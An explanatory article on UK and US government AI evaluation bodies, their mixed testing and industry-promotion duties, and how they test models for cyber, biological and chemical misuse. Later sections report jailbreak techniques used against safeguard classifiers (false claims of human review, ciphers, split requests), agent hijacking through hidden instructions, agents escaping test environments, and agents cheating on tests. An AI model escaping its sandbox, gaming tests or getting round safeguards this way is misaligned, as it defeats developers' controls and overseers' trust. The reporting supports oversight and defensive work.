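# Government AI evaluation bodies with both security-testing and industry-promotion duties

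## What these bodies test, and why they were given other duties

A government AI evaluation body is a public office that tests advanced AI models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, for abilities that could do serious harm. Governments worry most about models that can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The first two such bodies date from November 2023. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US center, now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. "Super intelligence" has been the US federal government's official term for AI since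 September 2026. The European Union and several Asian countries run similar offices.

Most of these offices do more than test AI systems. Many write voluntary guidance for companies, take part in international standards work or help domestic firms compete. When an office has none of these duties, the ministry above it often has them.

### How an evaluation body differs from its neighbours

Most of these bodies are not regulators, so they cannot issue binding rules or act against firms that break them. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) contrasts the US center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash-test cars, share the data with the public and prescribe national safety standards. The US center has no power to prescribe standards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points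 out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center's staff. The UK government ruled out regulatory powers for its institute at the start. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for decisions to release models, and does not give models a pass or fail in its evaluations. The main exception is the EU AI Office, which has enforcement powers.

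Evaluation bodies examine individual companies' AI models and report what they find. Standards organizations do not usually test products this way, but bring together engineers, mostly from industry, to agree on a technical specification that any firm may adopt.

Evaluation bodies normally work with the developer's agreement and can publish their findings, whereas intelligence agencies collect secrets, generally without the consent of the people who hold them, and report to a small circle inside government. The two fields still overlap, because the UK institute draws on specialists from the defence and national security community, and officials from across the US government may join the US center's tests.

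### November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute on October 26, 2023, according to a letter from his technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The founding paper followed on November 2, the last day of an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team with an initial £100 million. Ministers gave the taskforce's safety research and evaluations to the institute, while the technology secretary's department kept the work of finding new public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the country's AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

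On paper, the UK kept promotion close to testing but separate from it. The separation was never complete. Ministers expected the institute to "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI and wanted it to make the country a global hub for safety research. The government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also carried endorsements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the institute hoped to test.

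The American announcement came a day earlier, on November 1, at the same summit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the audience that she would call on academics and companies to take part because "the private sector must step up", Rappler reported in *US to launch AI safety institute*. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed the new institute inside NIST and, in its press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), assigned it to lead the evaluation of the most advanced models and to help develop standards for safety, security and testing.

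That pairing had a legal basis in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden issued two days before Raimondo's speech and the Trump administration has since revoked. In it, Biden told NIST to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". The same passage required guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples. The day after the speech, NIST (2023) invited outsiders to join a consortium on evaluation methods, which it described as a core element of the institute.

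The US center had two duties in its first week, probably mainly because it was housed at NIST, which has no enforcement powers but has long experience of measurement and of working with industry on standards. In June 2025, the center received an explicit mandate to strengthen the country's position against rivals and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### What the tests measure

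A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, even if the version sold to the public would not do it. In a harmless example, a tester plants ten errors in a small spreadsheet program and counts how many the model finds.

A safeguard test checks whether a model's refusals, filters and monitoring still work when people try to get around them. For example, if an AI homework tutor is instructed to give hints but never the full answer, testers might spend a day rewording requests, inventing excuses and splitting problems into pieces, and record how often the tutor gives a full answer.

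Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had. Suppose 200 beginners try to bake sourdough bread. All of them have cookbooks and internet search, and a random half also have a chatbot. If 60 of the 100 with the chatbot bake a decent loaf and 45 of the 100 without it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

"Uplift" also has a looser meaning, used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*: the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. A chatbot that repeats what a quick web search would have found gives a great deal of uplift in this sense but almost none in the strict one. In its early studies, the AI Safety Institute (2024) found that web search and language models often gave users broadly the same information. Models sometimes did better because they could coach a user and troubleshoot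 a failed attempt, but they were also wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off. Those studies tested models from 2023, but they still show why a high score on a capability evaluation does not establish that a model provides uplift. Agreed methods for measuring uplift are only now being developed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of November 24, opened a first draft of guidance to public comment until February 22, 2027.

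### One evaluation from start to finish

Government evaluators get access to most leading models through voluntary agreements with developers, often before release. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It also said that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can use these versions to learn what a model could answer if it didn't refuse, which matters because a determined attacker may find a way past the refusals. Evaluators need no agreement to test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Staff time limits how many models of either kind they can test. In 2024 the UK institute could not test every released model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power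 used to train them and how widely available they would be.

The testers then choose which threats to test for. The UK institute's first agenda covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. The US center's 2025 instructions are narrower and favour "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

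A threat as broad as "cyberattack" is too vague to test, so specialists break it down. For the UK institute, experts at the security company Trail of Bits divided an attack into stages and each stage into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out of a network. Testing starts with automated question sets, which give a broad but shallow picture. Testers use the results to decide where to send the red team, a group of experts who probe the model by hand and try to break its safeguards. Tests of AI agents, which plan and use tools such as web browsers, and uplift studies with human participants take more work than the question sets.

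Each method measures something narrower than the threat. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the UK institute found that language models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Answering questions correctly, however, is different from succeeding in a laboratory. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US center, treats this as a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Leaked questions can also distort results, because a model that saw them during training may remember the answers. For this reason, Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with the US center, keeps the data private.

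Evaluators next need a baseline, since a score means little without a comparison. The baseline may be human experts, people with only a search engine, or an earlier model. Many evaluations lack a human or other non-AI baseline, as Keller and colleagues complain. In the Trail of Bits study, for example, experts judged how well the models did each task, but no group attempted the tasks without a model. The study's conclusion that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks therefore rested on expert opinion. Comparison with an earlier model is cheaper but can mislead when the test is short. If the 101 microbiology questions are a random sample of the field, a score of 60% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way, so a newer model that scores 65% may be no better.

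The developer then receives the findings. The UK institute does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate and leaves the release decision to the company. The American agreements of 2026 likewise aim at "voluntary product improvements". Under these agreements, the findings also keep the government informed.

The last decision is whether to publish the results. In 2024 the UK institute planned to publish some of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders cannot check the work. The US center stopped publishing its assessments of models in 2026. When an evaluation body publishes nothing about a model, the public cannot tell whether the testers found nothing, found something and withheld it, or never had access.

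### What "unclassified" permits

The US center's task is to lead "unclassified evaluations", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of June 2025. These evaluations use no state secrets in their methods or data, so university scientists and private companies can help design them without security clearances. The evaluators can also publish their findings and share their methods with foreign partners and AI developers.

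The same condition rules out some of the most informative tests. Evaluators cannot put secret weapons data into a question set, or compare a model's attack plan with what an intelligence service knows about real attackers. An unclassified test can show that a model has mastered the open literature, but checking whether it has worked out something that governments keep secret requires people with clearances and a secure room. In 2023 the UK government argued for government testing on the grounds that only governments have the very sensitive knowledge such evaluations require. The US center's agreements of May 2026 allow for testing in classified environments.

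Unclassified tests are not always public. Outsiders cannot read all of Scale AI's chemistry questions, even though the questions contain no state secrets as far as anyone has disclosed.

### Guideline, voluntary standard, legal requirement

A guideline is an agency's advice. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft on how to test language models with automated question sets, and NIST hopes for its "voluntary adoption". A voluntary standard is a specification that a wider group has agreed on, usually in an industry-led organization, but firms may ignore it. A legal requirement is binding under a statute, a regulation or a contract.

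Voluntary guidance can become mandatory without a change of wording. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that contractors must now follow under federal procurement rules. Companies know this history, so they have good reason to comment on a NIST draft while it is still only advice. A government that wants to shape the market also has good reason to care who writes the draft.

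### Three duties

Nearly every country with an evaluation body works on security testing, standards and competitiveness, though not always in the same office. There are practical reasons to combine them. Few people can test an advanced model, and the same people know how to write a good testing guideline. Access to models is mostly voluntary, and companies may grant it more readily to an office that is useful to them. The June 2025 statement made the US center industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI.

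Any two of the duties can support each other or get in each other's way:

- Testing shows which measurements work and so improves standards, but once a test becomes a public standard, developers can tune their models to it.
- Credible testing helps domestic firms to fix flaws and win customers, but an office that must also help those firms has a motive to soften or delay bad news about them.
- Domestic firms gain when other countries adopt standards that suit their products, but foreign governments have less reason to trust a standard whose authors are openly seeking an advantage.

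The conflict between testing and competitiveness has drawn the most criticism. Critics of the US center told the Associated Press in November 2026 that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. They did not point to an altered report, and because the reports are now unpublished, outsiders have little means of checking for such changes.

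## The US center: six assigned tasks and how they fit together

In June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it six tasks. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the renamed center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial AI secure. The center's name has since changed, but all six tasks remain on its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

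### The six tasks

The first task is to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. The center works with other parts of NIST to produce advice on measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Developers have input on the drafts, and the companies and agencies that buy AI get a better way to compare products. This work can conflict with the center's testing agreements, because NIST's guidance promotes transparent, reproducible evaluations while the center shares its own pre-release results with developers in confidence.

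Lutnick also told the center to sign voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The security agencies learn what a new model can do, and the developer gets expert testing. The evaluations are limited to "demonstrable risks," which seems meant to exclude dangers that nobody can yet show in a test. His list of examples was open-ended but did not include AI agents that act without instructions. In October 2026, after several companies had said that their models escaped test environments, the center helped write guidance on that danger.

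The testing is in tension with the next task, which is to assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. Most readers of these assessments work in government and want to know how far ahead American companies are, and the center's own department wants those companies to win. One team at the center both compares US and foreign models and works with developers on pre-release tests, so a developer that shares an unreleased model is sharing it with people who also track its competitors.

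A separate task covers security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, for instance a coding assistant that writes insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Federal agencies and companies need to know about backdoors before they adopt a foreign model. American developers also benefit when a warning steers a customer away from a Chinese competitor. Lutnick spoke generally of finding vulnerabilities in US and foreign systems, but he assigned the search for backdoors only for adversaries' systems. A rogue employee could plant one in an American model too, so this restriction makes it harder for the center to present its methods as neutral standards. The center's reports on Chinese models come out of this task and the one on competition.

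One of the center's tasks is to coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to slides by NIST (2026), the taskforce's members in March 2026 included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of War and the National Institutes of Health. One of its goals is to pass findings to national security partners "for use in their mission space". Developers share models partly so that the center can help them fix weaknesses, but an agency that breaks into foreign networks could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to help it do so.

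Finally, the center must represent US interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. This task clearly benefits American developers and exporters, but it is the hardest to reconcile with testing. If the center published evidence that an American model could help a hacker, a foreign regulator could cite it as a reason to regulate, and the center would have to argue against a rule that its own work supported.

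The tasks can still draw on the same work. A good cyber test can help a developer before release, inform an intelligence agency, show how a Chinese model compares with an American one and supply a lesson for a guideline. The tasks conflict when someone has to decide who sees the results.

### What changed from 2023

Much of the original testing mandate survived. Lutnick kept the two jobs from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, guidance for industry standards and tests for harmful capabilities. He named chemical weapons as a further example and added the work on foreign systems, competition and foreign regulation. Several things disappeared:

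- The word "safety". In Lutnick's statement it occurs only in the institute's old name, and the tasks refer to security instead.
- Standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which the Commerce Department had assigned to the institute in November 2023. Another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, still works on detecting deepfakes.
- Test environments for researchers studying new risks and the known effects of AI, also part of the 2023 assignment.
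- The reporting duty that surrounded the institute's work. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their own safety tests. That duty lapsed with the order, and the center now depends on voluntary agreements.

The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. That instruction went to NIST as a whole, but like Lutnick's list, it shifts the focus from effects on society towards national security.

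The name change in autumn 2026 altered much less. It followed Executive Order 14434 of September 29, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order's title is given in *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer that the agency has since updated. The order directs agencies to use the new term in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On the center's page, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout the six tasks. The only other notable change is that the center now works on standards with "NIST staff", where Lutnick had named the Information Technology Laboratory. This may be only a change of wording, since the laboratory had been running much of NIST's AI standards work.

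### Teams, staff and money

The center is a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST and has offices in Washington and San Francisco. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams. The cyber team tests how well models can find vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and automate attack steps. The chemical and biological team evaluates computational skills, including predicting and designing biological molecules, and builds benchmarks to track both specialized scientific models and chatbots.

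The Applied Systems team measures AI in everyday use. Its uplift studies measure how much more productive people become with AI. The same experimental design, which is the subject of NIST's draft guidance on uplift, can measure how much faster an office worker finishes a report with AI or how much further a novice gets with a dangerous pathogen. In this case, the promotional and security duties share a method without any obvious conflict.

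The Agent Security team studies agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. According to NIST's March 2026 slides, the center built a replica of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built a system that attacks an agent, varies the attacks that work best and tries again. The center measures security by how much effort it takes to break each model. It prefers this approach because a fixed list of attacks often makes a model look safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts.

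A fifth team, Frontier Assessment, makes the comparisons between US and foreign models described above. The sixth, Partnerships, manages the center's agreements with developers and develops guidelines for the industry, so its staff depend on the goodwill of the companies they write guidance for.

None of the six teams was hiring when NIST updated its careers page on September 30, 2026. Nine months earlier, in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the agency had been looking for software engineers, cyber experts and biologists. In March it asked its outside advisory committee how to recruit AI researchers faster. That summer Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told a House committee that recruiting was difficult partly because people with the necessary skills can easily earn more at private companies. He said the center could "certainly benefit from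 more resources".

Those resources have been small and flat. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The first of those appropriations was for up to $10 million, in a year when NIST's overall budget fell by nearly 12%, FedScoop reported in 2024. Two House members asked for another $10 million in the next round but did not get it.

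The institute also won an award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government technology. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced the award in July 2024. Representative Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" and argued that safety work needed steady appropriations. In a statement reported by MeriTalk, the fund said that agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI before they used it, and that a central testing resource could save the government billions of dollars. So even under Biden, part of the institute's funding came with the expectation that it would help the government adopt AI.

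### Seventeen more tasks from the White House

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement. The plan recommended more than 90 policies and gave the center 17 assignments. Some concern security, such as keeping national security evaluations up to date. Others promote adoption. For example, NIST is to help federal agencies run their own evaluations and to measure how much AI raises productivity in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. Another assignment, to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, is political.

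One assignment, creating technical standards for high-security AI data centers, involves both security and growth. NIST, including the center, is to develop the standards with the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. In planning the work, NIST listed considerations it would have to balance, including security, "construction latency" and "operational friction". A stricter standard could delay a data center that the same plan calls for building quickly, so NIST and its partners have to decide how much delay the extra protection is worth.

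Andrew Kane, the center's chief of staff, appeared before NIST's advisory committee in March 2026 with slides that listed five focus areas. The first was to support the spread and adoption of AI in the US economy, and the second was to shape conditions abroad in favour of American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None mentioned biological or chemical weapons. Two months earlier, in preparation for a hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) had described the center mainly as a hub of technical expertise that tests advanced American and foreign models.

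The committee's description fits the center's daily work better. Later slides in the same presentation covered cyber, chemical and biological evaluations at some length, and most of the center's teams exist to test models. But the center chose to describe itself to its advisers through the five focus areas, which could describe a trade promotion office almost as well as a laboratory.

### What a developer gives and gets

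OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the center in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that the center later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) covered the announcement, which NIST later removed from its website.

In these agreements, the developer gives the center privileged access to its models before and after release. It also waives its terms of service, since such terms commonly forbid customers from trying to get around a model's safeguards. The waiver lets the center's staff try to jailbreak a model, meaning to persuade or trick it into answering requests it would otherwise refuse, without breaking the contract. In return, the developer receives the results in confidence and can use them to strengthen its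 safeguards. The center gets to improve its testing methods on the newest models.

The center also has agreements with universities, research organizations such as METR and SecureBio, and companies such as Scale AI. These give it private benchmarks and proprietary data, including data on how AI is spreading through the economy. More than 290 organizations take part through NIST's AI consortium. The center can therefore get some test material from outside the companies whose models it tests, which slightly reduces its dependence on them.

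If a developer declines, the center can still test a closed model after release as an ordinary customer, but without early access, the versions with reduced safeguards or the waiver. The public may have been using the model for weeks by the time the center's staff find a serious problem. The developer loses some expert feedback, which a large company can partly replace by hiring private testers.

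A company that wants the Commerce Department's goodwill might hesitate to turn away its testers, since the center regularly works with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that administers export controls. But the center also has reasons to accommodate developers. If a major one left, the center would lose access that it has no legal power to demand, and its claim to know the state of the art would be weaker. The center can therefore report bad news to a company privately at little risk, but criticizing the company publicly is riskier.

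The center published results at first. In late 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it reported on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, run jointly with the UK institute. Newer systems have long since surpassed both models, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the reports showed that a government body could test a commercial model before release and publish its findings.

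### From tests to guidance

The center's guidelines are now the main public product of its work with American developers. NIST AI 800-2, the draft on automated question sets, or benchmarks, came out on January 30, 2026. It explains how to decide what to measure and choose a benchmark, then how to run the test, and finally how to analyse and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also for procurement officials and business managers who have to judge other people's test reports.

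NIST said that the draft reflected the center's experience of evaluating advanced models with leading US AI organizations. That is plausible, because the center has also published research on how AI agents cheat on standard tests to get higher scores, which people would probably notice only by running many tests and reading the records. But outsiders cannot tell from NIST's general statement which recommendation came from which evaluation. Industry's influence is also hard to trace. The center invited comments until March 31 and said it did not plan to publish them, though they might be subject to public disclosure.

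The government also uses this expertise. In March 2026 the center signed a memorandum with GSA, which runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and buy AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the center will help agencies test performance, security and usefulness in their own work. GSA expects tools, help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and checklists that other agencies can use. Better tests should lead to better purchases, but they also give the center some influence over which companies win federal business, and those same companies may be lending it their unreleased models. The February 2026 initiative on standards for AI agents, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, is more openly promotional and aims to strengthen US dominance in AI.

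The most detailed security guidance came on October 16, 2026, from NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices respond to an Action Plan assignment to work AI into the standards, frameworks and best practices of incident response teams. Raunak and Cihon (2026), of NIST, had presented that assignment in May.

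The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or security measures its operator has set. If a company asked an agent to solve a puzzle on an isolated computer, and the agent found a way onto the internet to look for the answer, that would be a control incident even if it did no damage. If an outsider had tricked the agent into doing it, the agencies would count the action as instructed, so it would not be a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target.

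To prepare, a company should give each agent only the access it needs, discard each computing environment after one use, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway. It should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The Vanguard USA describes the later steps. Companies can place canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something it should not be able to reach. After an incident, they should preserve the model and its environment as evidence, and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. They should also voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to the center and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. The center encouraged this openness in the same year that it stopped publishing its own findings about the companies' models.

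As with the benchmark draft, NIST credited the center's practical experience, in this case its secure tests of advanced models and their safeguards, ExecutiveGov reported. Parts of the text support this. The warning about misconfigurations and the advice to let AI systems attack the controls only where a stray action could not harm critical systems both seem to come from people who have watched agents escape. Yet nine of the ten recommendations on technical controls cite existing NIST cybersecurity guidance, and none mentions a particular test. Much the same advice could have come from studying the incidents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026.

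The link is clearer in the center's work on agent hijacking. The center published its first experiments in January 2025 and released the improved test code. It later asked the public for advice on agent security, received about 400 submissions, and by March 2026 was planning guidelines. Outsiders can compare those guidelines with the published experiments but not with confidential pre-release tests, even if the center learned a lot from them.

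TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticizes the incident practices for leaving out the organizations that agents reach. The article, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. Those parties were not training or testing agents at the time, so they were not the document's main audience. Mitiga has an interest in selling protection to such organizations, but the gap is real, because a hospital whose network an agent has entered needs different advice from the laboratory that lost control of the agent. The NSA (2026) encouraged every organization that uses AI to adopt the practices, which broadens the audience but does not add the missing advice.

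NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, and published a road map for the update in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that may cause harm. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in the workshop behind the road map. Some warned that an AI agent's failure may unfold faster than human responders can react.

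## Tests for biological and chemical misuse

Evaluators test the smaller abilities needed to make a biological or chemical weapon, because directly testing whether a chatbot would help someone make one would be dangerous and illegal. They then judge how far the results apply to a real attempt. The cheapest tests are exams that the model takes alone. The most realistic tests have people work in a laboratory for weeks, and very few organizations have run them on a large scale.

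The US center has published little about its work in this field. Most of the public evidence comes from the UK institute, AI developers and outside researchers.

### Exams for models

Testers ask a model a set of chemistry or biology questions and mark its answers. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but the model may get some right by guessing or by eliminating the weak options. Open-ended answers are harder to guess, but an expert or a second language model has to mark them. Both kinds of test are easy to repeat, so evaluators can ask every new model the same questions and track how the scores change.

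Models' scores have continued to rise since the UK institute's early microbiology tests. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute wrote that the best models exceeded its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended chemistry and biology questions.

Low exam scores are the most informative. A model that fails textbook questions is unlikely to guide a novice through anything difficult, so evaluators can usually set it aside, but beating the experts doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Once most new models beat the experts, evaluators also can't use the comparison to decide which of them deserves more attention.

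NIST has tried to improve the statistics. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes NIST's AI 800-3, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. If a model answers 80 of 100 food safety questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy, the score it would get on the much larger pool of similar questions the testers could have asked, might be 74% or 85%. A government assessing a threat needs the generalized figure. NIST highlights statistical models that can estimate it with a more precise margin of error, provided that analysts specify the models correctly.

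### Protocols and troubleshooting

Testers can ask a model to write a protocol, which is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment such as growing baker's yeast in a flask, and have experts judge whether a beginner could follow it. In a troubleshooting task, testers describe a failed experiment and ask the model what went wrong. For example, if the yeast stopped growing after an hour, the model might have to work out whether the water killed it or it ran out of sugar. Scientists often learn such things from colleagues instead of books, so these tasks test what a novice lacks more closely than exam questions do.

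*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) notes that leading models also outperform experts on benchmarks for developing protocols and for troubleshooting. The UK institute asked non-experts to write a protocol for a demanding virology procedure. According to its trends report, those with a language model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible one as those with only the internet.

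That is uplift in the strict sense, but the outcome measured was a document. Someone with a good protocol must still measure small volumes accurately, keep samples clean and notice when something looks wrong, and a written test doesn't capture the mistakes people make when they do the physical work.

### Biological design tools

Besides chatbots, the relevant AI systems include biological design tools, which are models that developers train on scientific data such as protein or DNA sequences. A detergent company might use one to find an enzyme that still works in hot water. To test such a tool, evaluators can hold back some laboratory measurements, have the tool predict them, and check its predictions against them. They can also have it design new molecules, then score the designs with other software.

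The only firm check on a design is to make the molecule and measure what it does. Evaluators cannot responsibly do that with harmful molecules, so they need to use harmless substitutes, and they may not know how well the results apply to harmful ones. Anyone can also train an open-weight tool on more data after its release, so it may become more capable than it was when tested.

A high score also means something different for a design tool than for a chatbot, because design tools mainly help people who already know what to ask for and have a laboratory to make it in, while chatbots might help people who lack both the knowledge and the skill. However, an AI agent can operate a design tool for a novice, so testing chatbots and design tools separately could miss a risk that comes from combining them.

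The US center's chemical and biological team builds benchmarks for both the performance and the "utility" of specialized models, according to NIST. A drug company would be interested in the same results. The center promotes American AI as well as testing it, so a higher score is both good news about a product and a possible warning about misuse, and the center can't tell from the score alone which matters more.

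### The safeguard tests of 2025

The best-documented government safeguard tests come from 2025, when the US and UK bodies tested systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company classified as having "high" capability in biology. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. To guard against this, the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added a monitor to block dangerous answers, and planned to ban offending users and quickly fix any weaknesses it learned about.

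OpenAI first measured these defences on prepared sets of requests. The model's training prevented bad answers to 88% of the requests in one set and 97% in another, and the monitor scored 84% on a third, according to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*. If those figures applied to the same requests and the two layers failed independently, about 2% of the requests in the harder set would get past both (12% past the model, and 16% of those past the monitor). Real attackers, however, keep changing the wording until something gets through and then reuse it, so a low average failure rate may give little protection.

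Red teams imitate attackers. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Red teams also found seven universal exploits, each of which works across many harmful requests.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, first for ChatGPT agent and later for GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI gave the institute early versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the monitor that decides what to block. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its software, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters.

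CAISI tested the same product's security rather than its biological safeguards. It found two flaws that an attacker could combine with a trick on the AI agent to take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time. After CAISI reported the flaws privately, OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic reported a similar experience. Both government bodies tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The system monitors conversations for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The testers got past the filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, using simple ciphers, and splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless. One universal jailbreak led the company to redesign part of its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. Anthropic had given the testers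 versions of the system ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and the filters' scores. It concluded that deep access and repeated rounds made the testing more useful.

These accounts are good evidence that government testers found real weaknesses before criminals could use them, but weaker evidence that the final products were safe. As AI Lab Watch points out, once OpenAI had fixed the flaws that its testers found, it was unclear how hard the next one would be to find. The companies also wrote both accounts and could choose which findings to describe. Anthropic's later paper on its filters, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, acknowledges at the start that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

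The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is a better measure of their strength than the number of flaws. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Seven hours is not much for a determined group, but it would stop many casual users. The figure also comes from the most skilled attackers available to a government, so an ordinary person would probably need longer, at least until somebody shared a working method online.

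OpenAI has since written that it continued to work closely with outside groups on pre-release tests, and it lists the US and UK bodies and Los Alamos National Laboratory among its biosecurity partners. The statement includes no scores or flaw counts to compare with those of 2025.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A controlled laboratory trial measures uplift in hands-on laboratory work, which none of the cheaper tests do. Before 2026, such studies were rare, and those that existed had ten or fewer participants or were short.

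Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial to date on novices and synthetic biology, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet but no language models. The participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for a longer laboratory procedure, and independent assessors judged the results. The researchers registered their design in advance and settled the statistical analysis before they learned who had been in which group. This made it harder to choose a measure of success afterwards that supported their expectations.

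Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the workflow, which was the main endpoint, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the group with language models would have given it the higher rate.

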